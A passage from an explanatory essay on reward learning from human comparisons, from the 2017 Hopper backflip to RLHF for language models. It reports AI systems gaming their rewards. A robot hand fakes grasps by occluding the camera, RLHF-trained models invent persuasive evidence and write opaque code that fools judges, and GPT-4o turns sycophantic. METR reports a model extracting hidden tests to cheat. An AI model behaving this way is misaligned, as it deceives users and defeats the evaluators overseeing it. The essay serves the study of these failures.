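The person kept making comparisons as the Hopper improved, while the hand-written reward stayed fixed. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this continuing feedback mattered for learned rewards by collecting all the comparisons at the start, from an untrained policy. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, 700 for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The results were poor because the learned reward captured only part of the true one.

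Pong, a video game version of table tennis, was the most striking case. Some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so the early clips contained far more evidence that missing is bad than that winning is good.

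The Hopper would probably have had the same problem. Hardly any clips from its untrained policy can have shown a landing after a full turn, so the judge could teach the landing only once the robot had begun to produce landings, good and bad. The judge therefore had to keep giving feedback to teach the robot what a good flip was. Jian and colleagues' four-legged robot likewise flipped only when the program kept refitting its learned reward to recent attempts.

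The test doesn't show that being fixed handicapped the formula in the same way. A learned reward needs new answers because it is unreliable in situations that no clip has shown, whereas a formula gives the number its author intended even in situations the robot hasn't reached yet. An author who thinks of the landing can reward it from the start. Authors can revise the formula after watching a trained robot, but each correction takes far longer than a judge's answer.

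If the reward changes throughout training, its final version may not cover everything the robot learned. An early version may have trained the Hopper to fall backwards, a later one to jump first, and the last one to land, when the robot could already do the rest. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new policies from scratch. They mainly used the Half-Cheetah robot, and a program answered the comparisons instead of people.

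McKinney and colleagues varied the original robot's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original robot ran better, but new robots trained on its frozen reward did worse. The researchers learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new robots on each, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the result. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed a robot that already ran well. They suggest that the reward therefore had too little information about the stages between flailing and running, which a new robot has to go through.

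In a second test, a policy had to stay inside one of two connected rooms. Policies rarely visited the other room during training, and a single reward network sometimes assigned it values that were far too high. New policies trained on that network could earn almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures. The 2017 team averaged three, which may have given some protection, but the two-room test was far simpler than the Hopper.

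McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward can't train a new policy, the method has only trained a policy with the help of a changing reward, and hasn't really learned a reward function. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants one robot to flip, but it does matter for the claim that 900 comparisons captured what a good backflip is. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind reported freezing the learned backflip reward and training a second robot on it. OpenAI's hand-written reward has passed this kind of test, because other researchers have since used it to train their own Hoppers.

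### A reward that was easier to learn from

Two rewards can have the same best policy and still differ in how easily a robot finds it. In 2017, robots were trained on 1,400 answers from a program, with no human judgment involved. The program used the true reward to answer, yet these robots did slightly better on the standard tasks than robots trained directly on that reward. Christiano and colleagues thought the learned reward might be slightly better shaped, because it gave positive values to any behaviour that was usually followed by high reward.

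One conference reviewer called this result "highly unexpected". The reviewer argued that because the program's answers came from the true reward, learning from them should do strictly worse than learning from the reward itself. The reviewer wanted a more rigorous analysis and did not accept the authors' suggestion that the learned reward was smoother.

The reviewer was right that the answers can't contain more information about the goal than the reward that produced them. But a robot's success also depends on how easy the reward is to learn from, and more information doesn't always help. In another test, the team fitted a reward network to each clip's true total reward instead of to choices between clips. The totals contain all the information in the choices and more, but this worked much less well on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard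 for the network to predict.

The request for more analysis was fair, though. The paper mentions the bonus for varied actions only for robots trained on learned rewards, and those rewards were also rescaled. If the robots trained on the true reward had neither the bonus nor the rescaling, that difference could explain a small advantage.

Human judges can shape a reward more deliberately. In Enduro, a driving game, the score rises when the player passes other cars, but a program driving at random almost never does this, so answers based on the score were little help. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing a car, so the learned reward rose before the program had passed one. The program trained this way beat A3C, the reinforcement learning algorithm the team compared it with, but only matched DQN, an older algorithm that learned from the game's own score. The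 better-shaped reward made up for a weakness in A3C, and the same could be true of the backflip, since nobody knows which algorithm produced the clumsy one.

People's answers in Enduro suggest that they don't judge a clip only by what happens in it. Another conference reviewer suspected the same of the standard tasks, thinking that people respond to something like value, the reinforcement learning term for the reward a robot can expect from its current position onwards.

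Suppose that only an upright landing earns reward, and two clips end before the robot lands. In one, it jumps high while turning backwards. In the other, it slips and falls over. Both clips earn zero, but most people would pick the jump because it could turn into a flip. The learned reward then gives points for jumping while turning, long before the robot has ever landed upright.

Such points help the robot learn, but they can also mislead it. Rewarding promising positions can make it worthwhile to stay in them, and people who wrote rewards for Booth and colleagues' grid world made this mistake more than any other. A Hopper might collect points for launching itself backwards without ever landing the flip. A person still comparing clips would soon see these half-finished flips and start rejecting them, so good shaping and continued feedback may have worked together.

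People may instead judge clips by regret, which measures how far a robot's actions fell short of the best ones available. By this standard, a Hopper that starts a clip badly off balance and recovers could beat one that starts well and acts poorly, even if the second ends up in a better position. According to *Preference Transformer*, Knox and colleagues proposed a model of this kind in 2022 and studied it in simple grid worlds, where human answers also differed from those of a program that added up reward. If people judge by regret, the standard method misinterprets some of their answers because it assumes that they add up the reward in each clip.

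In a later experiment, a simulated Hopper learned to backflip from comparisons with no human judge. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, used a program to answer every comparison according to a backflip reward that they credit to the 2017 team. The program made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were too close. The robot first used 5,000 attempts to learn a model of how its body moves, then used that model to plan its actions.

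Liu and colleagues present the flip as a sign that their method can teach behaviours whose rewards are difficult to design by hand, although they used a hand-crafted reward to answer all the comparison questions. They show one example and don't compare it with a robot trained directly on that reward. That test would be very useful, because any improvement would have to come from learning through comparisons, not from human taste.

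### The closest repeat

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) came closest to repeating the original contrast. They trained one Hopper with TRPO on the 2017 backflip formula and another on 350 human comparisons.

A third Hopper learned by their own method, which combines a video with human ratings. A person sees a 0.3-second clip of the robot beside a clip of the desired behaviour and rates their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. The video for this test showed the best flip by the robot trained on the formula.

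| How the robot learned | Human answers | Score on the formula | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Video and ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

The scores are weak evidence of which flip was best, even though they overwhelmingly favor the formula. The first robot spent its whole training raising this score. The robot trained on comparisons never received it, and its judge may have cared about things the formula ignores. Copying a video of the first robot probably also gave the third an advantage over the second. Gandhi and colleagues note that the three robots had different objectives and that the first result is no surprise.

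The number of flips is a fairer measure, and by that measure the highest score is odd. The first and third robots each did two backflips, yet the first scored nearly six times as much. With the Hopper's usual step length, two full backward turns are worth about 1,570 points for spin alone. The rest of the formula can multiply this by at most about 5 if torques and speeds stay within the simulator's limits. Even a robot that almost completed a third turn would score no more than about 12,000 points.

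The first robot must therefore have collected thousands of points for something other than finished flips. It may have rocked back and forth, driving its motors hard on the way back and braking on the way forward. Or the formula may have counted commands for larger torques than the motors could deliver. Gandhi and colleagues don't discuss where the points came from. Either way, a robot can score high on OpenAI's formula without doing a good backflip, as one would expect if the formula caused the clumsy flip in 2017.

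The experiment put the comparison method at a disadvantage. Of the 350 answers, 200 were about clips of a robot moving at random, and only 150 were collected while it was learning, compared with about 675 in 2017. The people comparing clips also had a different goal, to fit as many backflips as possible into eight seconds. The table reports the best attempt for each method. It shows that a few hundred comparisons don't automatically beat the formula, but it doesn't rate elegance, so it doesn't show which method produces the more graceful flip.

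### A fairer test

A better experiment could use, say, eight programmers who had no part in developing either method. Each would spend an hour writing a reward function and another hour comparing clips, and half would do the comparisons first. The hour of writing would include time spent watching robots trained on earlier drafts. All the robots would have the same simulator rules and the same amount of practice. Someone would also have to tune the training settings separately for each kind of reward, because settings that work well for one can work badly for the other.

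Other people would then rate the flips without knowing how each robot had learned. They would see attempts picked at random, since the best attempt is a poor guide to a typical one, and judge whether each counts as a backflip and which of two looks better. *Preference Transformer* describes something similar for robots in a maze, with 40 sets of attempts from eight training runs per method and no labels identifying the methods. However, the researchers did the rating themselves and had also answered the comparisons used in training, so hiding the labels didn't solve the problem of robots being trained to the raters' own taste.

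With eight programmers, the result could be fairly convincing. If the two methods were equally good, raters would prefer the comparison-trained robot for at least seven of the eight only 3.5 percent of the time (9 in 256). With a single pair of robots, as in 2017, the learned flip would win half the time by luck. The programmers should also rate the flips, with their ratings counted separately. If they like their own comparison-trained robots more than strangers do, part of the elegance is personal taste.

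Finding out why one flip looks better would take more groups of robots.

| What trains the robot | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The programmer's formula | The starting point for the other groups |
| Comparisons answered by that formula | Whether a learned reward is easier to follow, with no human taste involved |
| Human comparisons, all collected at the start | Whether feedback has to continue as the robot improves |
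| Human comparisons throughout training | What human judgment adds to the formula's answers |
| The final reward from those comparisons, frozen, with a new robot | Whether the reward itself contains the good flip |

Each reward should be used to train several robots, because two training runs with the same reward can end differently. For a formula or a frozen reward, this takes only computing time, which is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2017. Li and colleagues' training runs took two hours. Each new robot taught by live comparisons also needs another hour of somebody's attention, so human time would be the main constraint.

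## Goals that people judge badly

Strangers could judge which of two backflips is better, because a good backflip is more or less one that looks good. Many other goals can't be judged reliably by how good the result seems. A false answer can sound right, and training on comparisons rewards whatever the judge prefers, even when the judge is mistaken.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post about the backflip also describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects. People compared clips of its attempts, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

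The judges saw a flat picture, which made distance hard to judge. A hand hovering between the camera and an object looks much like a hand closed around it, so a judge would choose between them more or less at random. The formula that turns choices into rewards gives equal totals to two clips that win equally often, so the policy gains nothing from a real grasp, which is harder than hovering. Even if the robot's sensors recorded the exact distance to the object, the judges' answers didn't depend on that distance and so would not have trained the learned reward to use it.

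OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth. The fix was easy, but somebody first had to notice the trick, and OpenAI doesn't explain how that happened. Anyone who watched the CoastRunners boat for a minute could tell that it wasn't racing. But watching the hand was what misled the judges, so more watching from the same angle wouldn't have caught the mistake.

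The backflip almost completely avoids this problem. The Hopper can't move towards or away from a camera at its side, so the camera shows its full position, and viewers can trust what they see when it appears to turn over and land upright.

### From clips to summaries

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: what people really want, what a judge with limited time approves, and what the learned reward predicts the judge will approve. The endless Pong rallies arose because the learned reward mispredicted what the judge would approve, an error that comparisons collected throughout training can correct. The robot hand exploited a difference between what judges approved and what people really wanted, and more answers from the same judges would not have removed it.

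Both gaps appeared when OpenAI applied the method to language instead of simulators. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million adjustable weights that could already continue a text. The language model was the policy, and short passages replaced the clips. Labelers picked the best of each set of four passages, and the program fitted a reward to their choices with a four-way version of the 2017 formula.

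A policy trained this way can drift into gibberish that the learned reward happens to score highly. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty:

R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the learned reward for a passage, π is the probability that the trained model writes it, and ρ is the probability that the original model would write it. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the original.

Two of the tasks were to continue a story in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" style. With 5,000 human choices per task, labelers preferred the trained model to the original 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. The team also trained a model on an automatic classifier that recognised positive product reviews, and labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time. This makes the same contrast as the backflip experiment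 but with better evidence, because it uses 1,024 story excerpts, each judged by a majority of three labelers.

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and news articles. Training on 60,000 human choices produced what the team called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news, but they liked it even better when a program copied the first three sentences of the source.

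Copied sentences usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were only 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick, and admitted that they did not detect this in time.

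The judges also often disagreed. When two of the researchers chose the best of four passages, they picked the same one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. They agreed with the labelers less often, between 38 and 46 percent of the time across the two sets of figures in the paper.

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), OpenAI tried again and managed its judges better. The team hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. It trained them, held video calls with them, and kept checking their choices against the researchers' own. The resulting 1.3-billion-weight model beat one nine times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Labelers also preferred its summaries to those the Reddit users had written.

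Some of this improvement still came from length, a surface feature. The judges tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, correcting for length cut the share of wins over human summaries from 70 to 65 percent, so most of the improvement remained.

In the same project, optimising a model too heavily against a learned reward produced bad summaries. One Reddit user, aged 28, asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised model summarised this as a misspelt rant about a "dude" who keeps putting it off. The learned reward was at fault, and any labeler could see that the summary was bad. Copying and padding were harder to catch because the labelers approved of them.

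### Confident judges, wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether training on human approval makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. A judge with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a judge had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests for it.

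The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computing or electronics who knew Python. They earned more for correct decisions. They saw 250 questions per task, with answers from the model before and after training, and didn't know which was which. For the reading task, the team tried two learned rewards. One was fitted to judgments of the same kind of task, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

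| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in judges' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, judges of the reading task did worse than chance. These judges used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the judges weren't being lazy.

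In the reading task, the trained model invented evidence that sounded more plausible than it had before training, and it stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. In the programming task, it wrote code that was hard to read, so judges relied on running a few tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests.

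The reward in the programming experiment wasn't learned from people. The team had too few human judgments of programs, so it rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, having seen that judges mostly relied on simple tests. This reward agreed with the judges nearly as well as they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), but it was still a written reward, and a weak one. This limitation doesn't apply to the reading results. Both models were small, with about 7 billion weights, and a larger one might have improved at the task as well as at persuasion.

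### Judges who like agreement

People can also prefer an answer because it flatters them. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began rolling it back on 28 April.

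The new model had done well in automatic tests, and a small number of users had liked it in a trial. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. This episode counts against trusting users' approval, but it also supports part of the 2017 argument, because the testers recognised a fault that they couldn't describe exactly and that none of the company's measurements captured. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned that guidance into a test that could block a release.

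*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When users described harmful conduct, including deceit and crimes, the models endorsed it 47 percent of the time (Stanford, 2026). In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. Yet participants consistently preferred the sycophantic models, according to The Decoder, so their ratings would reward sycophancy despite the harm it did.

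A slight preference for agreement can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out from the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues used. If training reaches its ideal end point, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user states something false, and that all agreeing answers have reward r₁ and all correcting answers r₀. If the model originally agreed with probability p, it now agrees with probability

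p′ = p exp(r₁/β) / (p exp(r₁/β) + (1 − p) exp(r₀/β))

Suppose judges pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. A model that agreed with 40 percent of false statements before training would agree with 64 percent afterwards if β is 0.2, and with 83 percent if β is 0.1. A model that agreed with only 1 percent would rise to 2.7 percent with β at 0.2, so a model that rarely agreed with false statements before training is fairly safe. In real training, rewards vary among the agreeing answers and among the others, and a few flattering answers with very high scores can matter more than the averages.

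*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined how biased human judges are, using three public collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. The study used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

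| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user was right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people most wanted support for the moral claims that least deserved it. Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim, so the bias depends on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

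Comparisons may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three different tests. Most of it was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. It adjusted these models directly, without a separate reward network, so the result may not apply to systems like GPT-4o. Still, a chatbot's sycophancy alone is weak evidence that human judges caused it.

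### Rewards that a program can check

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers. Those models did improve at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. So a written goal may be better when a program can test the result.

Language-model developers have moved toward rewards that a program can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason about mathematics and code largely from such rewards. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code against tests. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned rewards for this part of the training because they found that a model may exploit them during long training, and because retraining the reward model takes computing time and complicates the process. They still used learned rewards for general helpfulness, which no program could check.

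Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final stage of training with checkable rewards. During that stage, the rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent in OLMo 3 and from 92.0 to 93.5 percent in Tülu 3. The researchers didn't isolate the cause, but a checkable reward covers only what it checks, so a reward for correct sums doesn't discourage flattery.

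Models can also game the checks themselves, as they did with Wen's two easy tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In June 2026, METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

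| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. They come from an evaluation, so they don't show how the model learned to cheat, and METR notes that a task's wording can affect how often the model cheats. But each of these tasks had a program to score it, and the estimate still changed more than twentyfold depending on what METR counted as solving the task.

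METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Someone applying this definition has to look at the behaviour and judge whether it is what the task's designers wanted, as OpenAI did with the boat.

### Criteria written in words

When no program can test a goal, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria in ordinary language, and have a language model score each answer against it. This spares people from writing a formula or making thousands of comparisons. Jian and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-4o mini written criteria for judging a robot's backflip.

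The criteria can still be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Opus, to write rubrics for 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting the user "even when the user is factually wrong". They also had a rubric favouring the opposite of each value, and they trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric.

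After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the rubrics for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent for the opposite rubrics and 37.9 percent for a neutral one. The difference went the same way in all 20 pairs, but it was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went both ways.

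A rubric has an advantage over a learned reward because people can read it. The sentence about social harmony is plainly a mistake, and anyone who spots it can delete it before training begins. The advantage disappears if nobody reads the rubric, or if the model that applies it is as easy to fool as Wen's human judges.

### Help for the judge

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in a 2023 post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics had argued that RLHF made language models more useful, and so sped up AI development, without solving the harder safety problems. Christiano described having people evaluate a system's actions, perhaps with help from AI, as the simplest plausible way to make it do what they want. He thought simple versions would run into trouble, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate. But he saw getting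 the basic method to work as a step towards harder methods, such as those proposed in 2018 for tasks that people can't judge unaided. He also rejected the idea that any progress in RLHF is automatically progress in safety.

This reply largely accepts that unaided comparisons specify what looks right, so the defence depends on whether judges can be helped. The white lines in front of the robot hand were a simple form of help. OpenAI's 2020 post proposed giving people tools to evaluate answers faster and more accurately, and using human feedback to improve those tools. Leike and colleagues had suggested a similar approach in 2018.

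Wen and colleagues list several kinds of assistance researchers have tried with language models: splitting a task into parts, generating test cases, criticising an answer and staging a debate about it. They name one project that tested its method on subtle, misleading errors and say most of the others hadn't. The programming judges in their own study could run the code, but they were still wrong nearly half the time after the model was trained.

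People can also judge the reading task well when they aren't rushed, since its correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But at three minutes each, which wasn't enough for Wen's readers, the backflip's 900 judgments would have taken 45 hours instead of one. At the programmers' ten minutes each, they would have taken 150 hours.
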